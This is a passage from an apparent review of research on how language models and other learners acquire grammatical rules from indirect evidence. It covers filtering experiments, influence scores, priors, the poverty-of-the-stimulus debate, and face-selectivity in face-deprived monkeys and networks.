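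For those five constructions, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples, and accuracy fell less than when they deleted the influential sentences. They were comparing the strongest indirect evidence with average direct evidence, so the result doesn't show that indirect evidence is more important. A fair comparison would delete the most influential sentences of each kind.

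All of these results come from small transformers and one corpus. LSTMs and transformers lost different constructions when Patil and colleagues filtered their training text, so the influential sentences for an LSTM might also be different. The cutoff of 60,000 sentences is also arbitrary. When Dai and colleagues deleted only the top 20,000 for two of the constructions, they got about 60 percent of the effect.

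### Filtering with billions of words

Sindlinger and colleagues wanted to know whether influence functions can find evidence that is known to matter, so they first filtered out direct evidence and checked that the feature disappeared. They trained GPT-2-type networks on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, while the corpora in the earlier filtering experiments had no more than about 100 million.

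They filtered four constructions. Two were reflexives and negative polarity items such as *anymore*. The third was *there* with quantifiers, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". The last was the rule that lets English speakers ask "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?". The table gives accuracy in percent with the full corpus and then with the filtered one:

| Training tokens | Reflexives | Polarity items | *There* with quantifiers | *Which* and its noun |
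|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1 → 61.7 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 91.7 → 68.5 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
| 130 million | 59.6 → 56.9 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0 → 49.9 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 98.1 → 91.3 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

At the two larger sizes, three of the four filtered networks scored at or below chance. The score of 54 percent comes from only 100 pairs, so it is indistinguishable from guessing. Patil and colleagues' transformers kept about 80 percent of their above-chance performance after filtering. The larger experiment seems to contradict the smaller one.

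The most important difference is probably the breadth of the filters. Patil and colleagues deleted reflexives only after relative clauses, but Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence with a reflexive in it, and did the same for polarity items. The broader filter also removes Lorenz's building stones, so almost any learner should score near 50 percent.

The earlier networks' scores also had less room to fall. Both teams tested reflexives with the same set of minimal pairs, on which Patil and colleagues' full-data transformers scored only 53 percent. At 68 and 130 million tokens, even deleting every reflexive made hardly any difference, because the full-data networks scored below 60 percent. Low starting scores can't explain why filtering did so little harm to constructions that Patil and colleagues' networks handled well, such as agreement between *those* and its noun, but the filters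 for those constructions were narrow.

The effect of scale alone is harder to assess. More text raised the full-data scores, so filtering could lower them further. But for *there* with quantifiers, filtering lowered the score by 23 points at 68 million tokens and only 7 at 5.6 billion, so more text does not always make direct evidence harder to replace. The smaller drop may also be due to cases the filter missed. It caught 78 percent of the cases in a sample that Sindlinger and colleagues checked by hand, and roughly a fifth of the direct evidence in billions of tokens is still a lot. They also used a larger network for the largest corpus, so the last two rows of the table differ in more than the amount of text.

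Both of the larger filtered networks were trained without reflexives, yet one scored 30.5 percent and the other 49.9. With 1,000 test pairs, that difference is too large to come from the choice of pairs. A network trained without *herself* or *themselves* may happen to rate one above the other whatever the subject is, and would then get whole groups of pairs right or wrong together. Each network was trained only once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

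Two of the losses are doubtful for other reasons. The grammatical sentence in a polarity pair is often longer, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore", and adding up log probabilities penalizes longer sentences. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering the training data lowered accuracy from 86 to 54 percent, but only from 99 to 91 percent when Sindlinger and colleagues divided by length. The second pair is no more trustworthy, since a network that has never seen *anymore* should not get 91 percent right, and the extra word may now be an advantage. The loss for *which* and its noun is doubtful because the full-data networks were below chance at every size except the largest, where they reached only 58.7 percent.

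The two teams removed different kinds of sentences, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones. Applying Patil and colleagues' narrow filters to the larger corpus, and training several networks per condition, would show whether scale changes the results.

Sindlinger and colleagues also filtered facts, and the loss there looks small. They tested relations such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, and counted a fact as known only if the network ranked the right answer first under three wordings. For each fact the full-data network knew, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common. On facts that the corpus supported, accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent in one corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent in another.

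Many more facts changed than these averages suggest. In the first corpus, the full-data network got 113 facts right, and the filtered one got 52 of those wrong, or 46 percent. In the second, the filtered network got 261 of 659 wrong, or 40 percent. The averages fell by less than four points because the filtered networks also got 30 and 158 facts right, respectively, that the full-data networks had got wrong. Deleting *Warsaw* can help a network give the right capital for the Czech Republic by eliminating a wrong answer. Some facts would probably have changed in both directions between any two training runs, so the filter may not have caused all of these losses.

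### Do the scores find evidence known to matter?

Sindlinger and colleagues then checked the influence scores against the direct evidence. They took test items that the full-data network got right and the filtered one got wrong and, for each, looked at the ten most influential sentences in a sample of about five million. At the largest size, direct evidence made up 86 percent of the best method's top ten for *there* with quantifiers, about 50 percent for polarity items and for *which*, 30 percent for reflexives, and at most 35 percent for facts. A simple search for shared words reached 100 percent on reflexives because it only had to find the same pronoun.

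Direct evidence is so rare that a random choice of sentences would contain far less than 30 percent. The other 70 percent could be indirect evidence or errors, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of these sentences contained something relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a network learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia corpus, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both.

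This is weak support because almost any English sentence has something in common with a test sentence, and a researcher looking for a connection will usually find one. Dai and colleagues had better evidence in this respect because they deleted the sentences and retrained. However, they had not independently established that their sentences were important, as Sindlinger and colleagues had. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by filtering out the direct evidence, ranking the remaining sentences with the filtered network, and then deleting the top-ranked ones.

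### One mechanism for several constructions

A ranking of sentences also doesn't explain how they help. To find out, researchers can test whether the network processes two constructions the same way internally. If it does, sentences containing one could plausibly have helped it learn the other. Jumelet's finding that LSTMs use a general notion of monotonicity was an early result of this kind.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies sentences like "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In both, a phrase near the start (the filler) acts as the object of *ate*, which leaves a gap where the object would normally be. The paper covers seven constructions with this property, including questions, relative clauses and sentences with a fronted object, such as "Actually, the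 boy, the man liked".

They worked with transformers from the Pythia family and with pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end there, but the second needs an object, such as *him*. Let s be the network's activations at some position in the first sentence, and b its activations at the same position in the second. They looked for a direction a, of length one, such that replacing b with

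b + (s·a − b·a) a

would make the network treat the second sentence as if it were complete. The replacement gives b the same value as s along the direction a and changes nothing else. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted only a.

They then learned a direction from six of the constructions and applied it to the seventh. It changed the network's predictions there too, and by much more than in two control tasks. One control was agreement between a subject and a distant verb. The other used verbs with and without objects, where the possible continuations were the same as in the real test. This second control ruled out that the direction represented only "the sentence can end here".

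Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well on others, and rare constructions tended to benefit most from directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a network is trained on too few examples of a rare construction to develop a separate mechanism for it, so it relies on one it developed for a common relative. Relative clauses were an exception, since their directions transferred poorly even though they were the most common of the seven constructions. Boguraev and colleagues also found that fronted objects, which are rare, benefited surprisingly little, and they attribute this to how few properties fronted objects share with the common constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) nevertheless describes fronted objects as a typical beneficiary.

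The shared mechanism is also less abstract than the rules in a grammar book. Transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, even within one construction. Directions learned from single-clause sentences worked only partly when the filler and gap were in different clauses.

None of this shows that the network learned one construction from another. Boguraev and colleagues did not withhold any construction from training, and a network trained on many examples of each might have found a common solution from direct evidence alone. They also cite an earlier experiment in which LSTMs trained on some filler-gap constructions generalized little to others.

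The finding gives researchers a prediction for checking influence scores in data attribution. If questions and clefts ("It was the gazelle that …") share a mechanism, questions should rank highly among the influential sentences for clefts. Deleting the questions from the training data should weaken both the network's preference for correct clefts and the shared direction. If the preference weakened but the direction stayed intact, the deleted sentences probably affected something else, such as how often certain words occur together. This test would help with the main weakness in the results of Dai and colleagues, where a drop in accuracy could mean either that a network had lost a rule or that its preferences about the templates had shifted.

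## Why learning from indirect evidence also needs a prior

Suppose an experimenter has found every sentence that helped a network learn a construction it never saw. The list would still not explain why the network got the construction right, because the same sentences are also compatible with getting it wrong. The standard example is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as *is* or *can*. Two possible rules are:

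- Move the first auxiliary to the front.
- Move the main auxiliary, the one that belongs to the main verb, to the front.

Both rules turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" They also produce the same question from "The boy can see the dog that is barking", where *can* is both the first auxiliary and the main one. They produce different questions from "The dog that is barking can swim". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking can swim?" A learner who has met only questions like the first two has no direct evidence favoring either rule.

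### Rules that agree on everything seen so far

Many other rules fit the simple questions too. One rule moves the main auxiliary unless the subject contains a relative clause, in which case it puts the last word first. This rule is silly, but it makes no mistakes on the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ only for emeralds that nobody has examined yet, which are like the sentences an experimenter withholds.

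Suppose a test has ten withheld sentences with two auxiliaries each, and a rule picks one auxiliary in each sentence. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible rules, and all of them fit the training data, which contain none of these sentences. For any one sentence, half of the rules pick the main auxiliary, so a learner that treated every rule consistent with its data as equally good would have no reason to choose either auxiliary. Training on more simple questions would not help, because all 1,024 rules fit those as well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any bias can do no more than repeat what it has seen.

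The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, generalizes this result. There are 1,024 possible languages, one for each way of answering. Any answer a learner gives for a sentence is right in half of them, so every learner averages 50 percent across all the languages. Learning works in practice because real languages are not a random sample of these. In most of the 1,024, the choice of auxiliary would vary between sentences without any pattern. A learner does well when its bias suits the patterns in its data.

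A learner also needs a prior to use indirect evidence. The statement "The dog that is barking can swim" shows that *that is barking* goes with *the dog*. But this helps with questions only if the learner tends to group words in questions the same way as in statements, and that tendency is a prior.

### Whether the original question survives

If every generalization depends on a prior, a researcher who shows that a network learned a rule from related sentences cannot conclude that it needed no prior. This partly supports the objection that it is pointless to ask whether a surviving feature came from a prior or from indirect evidence, since the answer is always both.

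But a general prior leaves more to the data than a target-specific one. A network that only favours rules that treat groups of words as units might learn from English text to move the main auxiliary, and learn a different rule from text in another language. So the useful question is how specific the prior is, which an experimenter can test by changing the rest of the training text.

A prior can also come from earlier training. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a *blick*. Children tend to favour shape, so they would apply the word to other triangles, but a learner who favoured colour would apply it to other blue things.

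Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained a small network to name artificial objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, using names that depended only on shape. They then gave it an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and three others that each matched that object in one of these properties. Before training, the network picked the same-shape object as the most similar 35 percent of the time, which is about chance. After training on three examples of each of four kinds of object, it did so 80 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, networks that learned names based on colour came to favour colour.

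The network learned the shape bias from the data, but having separate input units for shape, colour and texture made the bias easier to learn. When Feinman and Lake switched to pictures, they found that a network with random weights already favoured shape if the texture was part of the coloured image. They had to give texture its own input channel to remove this initial bias. So even when a network has learned a bias from data, we still have to explain what made that bias easy to learn.

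### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Linguists have debated a similar question about children since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky introduced the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Applied to questions, and following the outline that Yang and colleagues give, it runs as follows:

1. A child has to find the correct rule for questions among many possible rules.
2. What the child hears is limited and does not rule out most of the incorrect ones.
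3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. A learner with only general biases would not reliably do so from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have biases that are specific to language.

Some evidence supports the second and third steps. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in a thousand sentences addressed to children distinguishes between the two rules, though they found about one in 450 in their own corpus, which also includes other speech and simple books. In the experiment that researchers usually cite, children under about four and a half formed 38 percent of the difficult questions correctly, and older children 80 percent. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) point out in *How poor is the stimulus?* that most of the mistakes were still compatible with a rule based on sentence structure. A typical mistake would be "Can the dog that is barking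 can swim?", which has the right auxiliary at the front but repeats it later.

The counting argument shows that children need some bias, but not that the bias is specific to language, so the conclusion depends on the fourth step. Experimenters can test that step by training a general-purpose neural network on about as much text as a child receives and seeing which rule it follows. If the network learns the correct rule, the result casts doubt on the fourth step. A failure would give the step some support, but a different general-purpose learner might still succeed.

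### Architectures that follow different rules

McCoy and colleagues began with artificial English made from 75 words. Their networks read a statement followed by an instruction to either copy it or turn it into a question. When a training statement had a relative clause in its subject, the instruction was always to copy it, so every question in the training data fitted both rules.

The networks differed in their recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word, and in their type of attention, which lets a network look back at the input while it writes its output. Location-based attention decides where to look without checking which words are there, and content-based attention checks them first. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind from different random weights. They then tested them on questions where the rules disagree and counted only the first word,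 because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. The table gives the median percentage of questions that began with the main auxiliary:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed on ordinary sentences | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

None of these components has an obvious connection with grammar, yet changing them could reverse the rule a network followed. GRUs and LSTMs are similar designs that engineers often treat as interchangeable, but a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. When McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent. Having no limit may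 make it easier for a network to count words, which would help it learn rules based on word order.

A second task showed that the GRU's 78 percent on the main auxiliary did not come from a general bias towards rules based on sentence structure. The networks had to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, choosing between *swims* and *swim*. The training data fitted both a rule that the verb agrees with the subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The same kind of GRU had a median score of zero, so it nearly always made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

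Only one design followed the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 percent. It processed each sentence along a parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. McCoy and colleagues supplied the correct trees, so this network had information that the others had to work out from the words. When the training data clearly supported moving the first auxiliary, the tree-based network learned that rule instead and got the first word right 100 percent of the time. Its general prior for structural rules determined what it learned only when the data were ambiguous.

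McCoy and colleagues also tried to provide indirect evidence by training a GRU without attention on both tasks at once, with the data for one task clearly supporting the structural rule. This made little difference until they made the sentences in the two tasks more alike. Then clear evidence about questions raised the score for verb agreement from 4 to 99 percent, but clear evidence about agreement did not improve the score for questions. The improvement may have been due to leakage, because the question data included statements like "My zebras by the yak do read", in which a verb agrees with its subject across another noun. McCoy and colleagues think the network learned agreement from those sentences rather than transferring a general principle from questions.

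### The same architecture with a different objective

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need built-in syntactic structure to generalize as people do. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers also strongly preferred rules based on word order. Both papers trained networks to convert one sentence into another, using an objective that scored only the output. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives and found that the choice of objective probably explains much of the failure to generalize as people do.

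Transformers did best when trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question after it. They began about 75 percent of the difficult questions with the main auxiliary, averaged over five random starts. Predicting every word was the only objective that consistently led to structural rules on all five tasks that Ahuja and colleagues tried. GRUs also followed the structural rule on questions when trained to predict every word, but not when trained to predict only the output.

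Ahuja and colleagues suggest that learning how words form phrases helps a network predict whole sentences. A network can copy "The dog that is barking can swim" without learning how the words are related. But it will predict the sentence word by word more accurately if it has learned that *the dog that is barking* is a complete subject, so an auxiliary may come next. Both tasks used the same sentences, but the indirect evidence in them was more useful for prediction than for copying.

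Random variation still mattered. In one version of the experiment, transformers had to predict only the question, one word at a time. The five 12-layer networks had the same architecture, objective and training data. Three followed the main-auxiliary rule perfectly, but the average was 60 percent, so the other two must have got almost every question wrong.

A single network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that was right on 30 percent of the difficult questions and searched for attention heads (the parts that use information from earlier words) to switch off. Switching off one set left a network that got all of these questions right, while switching off another left one that got them all wrong but still did perfectly on ordinary questions. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. A network that fails a behavioural test may therefore still have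 learned something of the rule. However, the search for the correct rule used 100 of the withheld questions, which are direct evidence that the network never had.

To explain why networks come to favour structural rules, Ahuja and colleagues propose a general bias towards simple explanations. They compared grammars with Bayes' rule,

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar),

where simpler grammars have a higher prior probability. Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule if nothing but the auxiliary matters. But a grammar for whole sentences can describe a phrase once and reuse it in subjects and objects, while a grammar based on word order has to describe it again in each position. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers tended to generalize structurally when a structural grammar had the higher probability, and failed to do so in a case where a word-order grammar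 had it. This is a correlation across a few artificial data sets, but it is the pattern that a general bias would produce.

Simplicity also depends on what counts as basic. Goodman noted that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" complicated, since they would have to mention a date to define it. In a neural network, the architecture helps determine which operations are basic, so a bias towards simplicity may favour different rules in different architectures.

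### Text that resembles what children hear

Artificial sentences may contain clearer evidence of structure than children get. Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in about 8.6 million words of speech addressed to children. They left in the direct evidence because it was already rare. The networks predicted new text better than a 5-gram model and did well on many tests of grammar.

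For statements like "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the researchers compared six possible questions. Each put either the first auxiliary ("has") or the main one ("did") at the front, then deleted the first, the main one or neither from its original position. The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. Both architectures most often favoured questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which put the first auxiliary at the front and delete the main one.

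Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same kind of speech. The networks nearly always got the first word right in ordinary questions. In the difficult ones, they chose the statement's first auxiliary more often than its main one, but this depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. With some pairs, the networks usually chose the same word wherever it was in the sentence, and with others they usually chose an auxiliary that was not in the statement. A test that allowed only two answers would have missed this. Training the networks on all the child-directed speech first, which gave them far more indirect evidence, helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse.

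These results count against the view that any learner good enough to capture the statistics of children's input will also find the right rule for questions. They don't settle whether a learner needs a bias towards hierarchical structure or whether some other general-purpose learner would find the rule without one. Yedetore and colleagues lean towards thinking that a bias is needed, because LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners of text available and should have been able to use clear evidence if it was there. But they tested only these two architectures, and their corpus was slightly smaller than the 10 to 33 million words that American children have heard by the age of three. It also contained none of the intonation, gestures and surroundings that accompany speech.

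### Four phenomena at once

Yang and colleagues used more varied text, in corpora of 10 million to 100 million words. In the corpora of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena from the debate about children: questions, reflexives (which linguists study as binding), *wanna*, and islands. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. English speakers can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

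For the corpora of up to 50 million words, they compared a filtered version with one that contained direct evidence at its natural rate. The table gives accuracy in percent at 50 million words, averaged over three networks of each neural type:

| Phenomenon | Transformer, filtered | Transformer, with direct evidence | LSTM, filtered | LSTM, with direct evidence | 5-gram, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
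| Islands | 72.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Questions | 53.8 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 65.1 | 62.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 43.1 |
| *Wanna* | 84.9 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 74.6 |

The transformers trained on filtered text scored above chance on all four phenomena, even with only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers can extract structural rules from indirect evidence alone. That conclusion is hard to accept for questions, because the 5-gram model, which cannot represent sentence structure, did better than the transformers at every size of filtered corpus. More text did not improve the transformers' scores on questions, and those trained on 100 million words that included direct evidence were at chance. The transformers' scores on questions probably reflect short strings of words that happen to be more likely in the correct sentences.

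Binding is a more convincing case. The 5-gram model scored below chance, while the filtered transformers improved from 52.8 percent at 10 million words to 57.6 percent at 30 million and 65.1 percent at 50 million. They still learned more slowly than children, who reach about 89 percent by age six, though on a different kind of test. The transformers with direct evidence reached only 73 percent at 100 million words.

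The differences for *wanna* show how much scores can vary for other reasons. Yang and colleagues put back direct evidence only about questions and reflexives, so it should not have taught the networks anything about *wanna*. Yet *wanna* scores differed between the two versions of the corpus by 10 points for the transformers and 8 for the LSTMs, in opposite directions.

They then gave small transformers three additional biases and trained them on 10 million words:

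- In the first, the network started by training for 2,000 steps on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. This was meant to encourage it to look for nested structure.
- Another used the output of a parser to push the network's attention towards words that are close together in the grammatical structure of the sentence.
- The third made it hard for the network to look far back in the text, and relaxed this limit during training to imitate a child's growing memory. The penalty shrank by 40 percent with each pass through the corpus, so by the tenth pass it was down to about 1 percent of its initial strength.

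The parser-based bias was the most effective on three broad tests of grammar, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. The parser helped with questions and binding, while the brackets and the memory limit together helped with islands. A general bias towards structure can therefore make a network better at grammar without leading it to the particular rules that linguists consider hard to learn. The parser also added information that was not in the training text, as did the correct trees that McCoy and colleagues supplied, so its benefits do not show what a network could do with only an innate bias towards structure.

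### The case that the text is too poor

A network that seems to follow a rule in simple cases may be following a different rule that gives the same results in those cases. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, make this criticism of earlier work that credited networks with learning islands. In English, a gap inside an island can become acceptable when the sentence has a second gap elsewhere. One such exception is the parasitic gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where *who* is the object of both *talking to* and *annoy*. Adding *you* after *annoy* fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical. A similar exception, across-the-board movement, occurs in phrases joined by *and*, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

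Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such sentences. They measured each model's preference for leaving the second gap open as

d = log P(*soon* | preceding words) − log P(*you* | preceding words).

After *who*, d should be positive. GPT-3, trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of a child's input, met this condition for 41 percent of the parasitic gaps and 72 percent of the across-the-board sentences. No other model exceeded 31 percent on either.

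A model might favour *you* here just because it is a common word, so Lan and colleagues also tested whether d was higher after *who* than in a matching sentence with *that* and no gaps. GPT-3 and another very large model now did well. A transformer trained on a Wikipedia corpus equivalent to about eight years of a child's input passed on 57 percent of the across-the-board sentences but only 14 percent of the parasitic-gap sentences. In the other 86 percent, *who* did not increase the network's preference for the second gap. This would happen if the network had learned that each question word goes with exactly one gap, a rule that works for almost every sentence in Wikipedia.

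To test whether the architecture or the training text caused the failure, Lan and colleagues added 200 generated sentences with these constructions to the corpus and retrained the transformer. On the comparison with *that*, its score rose from 57 to 97 percent for across-the-board sentences and from 14 to 66 percent for parasitic gaps. On the stricter measure, the scores rose only to 36 and 5 percent, respectively. They tentatively conclude that the network had failed partly because the original text contained too little evidence, which supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

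The retraining shows that this transformer can use direct evidence, but not that the original text lacked usable indirect evidence. Another general-purpose learner might have found some, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The added sentences also closely resembled the test sentences, and the retraining used only one random start. Following Yedetore and colleagues, Lan and colleagues stopped training when the loss on new text had not improved for more than two passes through the corpus. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers often began to follow structural rules long after they had mastered ordinary sentences, so both groups may have stopped too early, though nobody has tested whether longer training has this effect on child-directed speech.

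### Why architecture and data cannot share the credit

After results like these, it is tempting to ask how much of a feature is due to the architecture and how much to the data. Suppose an experimenter trains two architectures on a full corpus and a filtered one and gets these scores, in percent:

| | Full data | Filtered data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Architecture B | 88 | 55 | 33 |
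| Difference | 2 | 30 | |

The architecture makes a difference of 2 points with full data and 30 points with filtered data, so neither figure is the effect of architecture in general. The effect of the data likewise depends on the architecture. Statisticians call this mutual dependence an interaction, and its size here is 30 − 2 = 28 points.

Architecture A with full data scores 35 points higher than B with filtered data, but how much of that difference is credited to the architecture depends on which factor is changed first. Starting from B with filtered data, changing the architecture first adds 30 points, and then changing the data adds 5. If the data are changed first, they add 33 points and the architecture adds 2. The architecture's share is therefore 86 percent or 6 percent, depending on an order that has nothing to do with how the networks learned. Averaging the two orders gives 16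 points for the architecture and 19 for the data, but no comparison in the table shows a difference of either size.

Koffka's electric current has the same property, since it is the product of force and conductivity. In 1974 the biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environment, using the example of two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each built.

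An interaction can be an artefact of the scale, because scores near 100 percent have little room to differ. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), tests for this by stretching the scale near its ends. The architectures then differ by 0.2 with full data and 1.5 with filtered data, so this interaction remains.

McCoy and colleagues found a strong interaction in their experiment on questions. They wanted to know whether the tree-based network had succeeded because of its structure or because of the correct parse trees. They gave a sequential network the same information as brackets in the text, and gave a tree-based network trees with the wrong shape. The scores are the percentages of questions that began with the main auxiliary:

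| | Without correct parses | With correct parses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential network | 1 | 35 |
| Tree-based network | 5 | 99 |

Tree structure alone added 4 points and parse information alone added 34, but together they added 98. An experimenter who had tested tree structure without ever supplying the correct parses would have concluded that the structure hardly matters.

Training each architecture on each data set can show whether one architecture depends more on direct evidence than another does. This requires several networks per combination, because the interaction between architecture and data combines the random variation of four averages. With five networks per combination and a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the interaction is 8 × √(4/5), or about 7 points, so the interaction has to reach about 15 points to be significant. The 28 points in the example would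 be enough. Yang and colleagues found that filtering had opposite effects on *wanna* in transformers and LSTMs, but they had only three networks per combination, and the scores of the LSTMs trained with direct evidence had a standard deviation of 17 points.

If the result holds up, architecture A has a stronger prior for the feature than B, at least when both train on the filtered text. To test whether that prior is general or target-specific, the experimenter could also remove the indirect evidence, as Misra and Mahowald did for "a beautiful five days", and see whether A keeps its advantage.

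Another corpus could contain examples of a rival rule, like the data that taught the tree-based networks to move the first auxiliary. The experimenter could add more of these examples until the network stops following the target rule, then repeat the test with the two rules swapped. If the network needs 1,000 examples to learn the rival rule and only 10 to learn the target, the ratio measures how strongly the prior favours the target.

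## Face-selective units without faces, in monkeys and networks

Researchers have withheld faces from both monkeys and neural networks, and have also looked for responses to faces in untrained networks. The results seem to conflict, partly because terms like "face processing" cover several different features.

A single unit or brain region is face-selective if it responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Detection is the ability to tell faces from everything else, and identification is the ability to tell one person from another. A network could have one of these without the others. For example, it might distinguish two people by hair colour, using units that respond just as strongly to dogs and rugs.

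Even selectivity has more than one definition. Some researchers divide a unit's average response to faces by its response to the next-best category. Others use an index that takes variability into account:

index = (average for faces − average for other pictures) / √[(variance for faces + variance for other pictures) / 2].

Suppose a unit's average response is 13 to faces and 10 to everything else. The ratio is 1.3 however much the responses vary, but the index is 3 if their standard deviation is 1 and 0.3 if it is 10.

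### Monkeys raised without faces

For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When he showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart in both species. He next let each monkey see the faces of only one species for a month. Afterwards, the monkeys could tell apart only faces of that species and had great difficulty regaining the ability for the other.

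Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, found what looks like the opposite result. They raised three macaques without letting them see faces. The carers wore welder's masks, according to the New Statesman, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. Brain scans showed that the three macaques lacked the usual face patches, regions that respond more to faces than to objects. Unlike normally raised monkeys, they also didn't look preferentially at faces.

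The brain scans don't contradict Sugita's findings, since he tested behaviour. A monkey might tell faces apart without having a region devoted to them. The looking results do conflict, because one group of monkeys preferred to look at faces and the other did not.

A difference between species might explain this. Sugita's monkeys were Japanese macaques, and *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, describes differences in how Japanese and rhesus macaques respond to the faces of other species. But the review also cites work in which three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces seemed to have a rough representation of them. An early preference for faces might fade if a monkey sees none for months, but it evidently did not fade in Sugita's monkeys, so the conflict remains unresolved.

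Arcaro and colleagues could rule out a general effect of the unusual upbringing, which makes the missing face patches easier to interpret. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by members of the team, the monkeys' regions selective for hands, bodies and scenes developed in their usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as normal ones. Either the monkeys had missed a critical period, or their early visual experience differed in some other important way.

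Normally raised monkeys aren't born with face patches either. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that the patches emerged gradually in four infants scanned repeatedly, two of them followed closely from the age of 10 days to over two years. Deprivation therefore seems to prevent the patches from developing, which is evidence against a target-specific prior strong enough to produce them without any exposure to faces. A weaker prior is still possible, because the deprived monkeys showed weak and variable responses to faces where the patches normally form.

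Sugita's result is compatible with a target-specific prior. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) cited monkeys like his, along with newborn babies, against the view that face recognition develops slowly through experience. But his monkeys had seen many objects, and learning about those could have helped them tell faces apart. They might also have learned something about faces from the test photographs, which is the problem Lorenz raised about testing sticklebacks with dummies.

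Monkeys can also feel their own faces, even when their carers wear masks. Like the voices of Gottlieb's ducklings, this is indirect evidence that an experimenter could easily overlook. Touch or hearing may also help explain why adults blind since birth have face-selective brain regions.

Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue in *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019) that face processing develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex, with no program specific to faces. They are proposing a general prior that needs suitable data. Training a network without faces can test whether such a prior could be enough.

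### An AlexNet that never saw a face

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, trained AlexNet on photographs without faces. They started with ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures, which fall into 1,000 categories. They screened these with a face detector, then had two people check the rest, to remove pictures containing human or primate faces and artwork or cartoons with human-like faces. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 pictures left.

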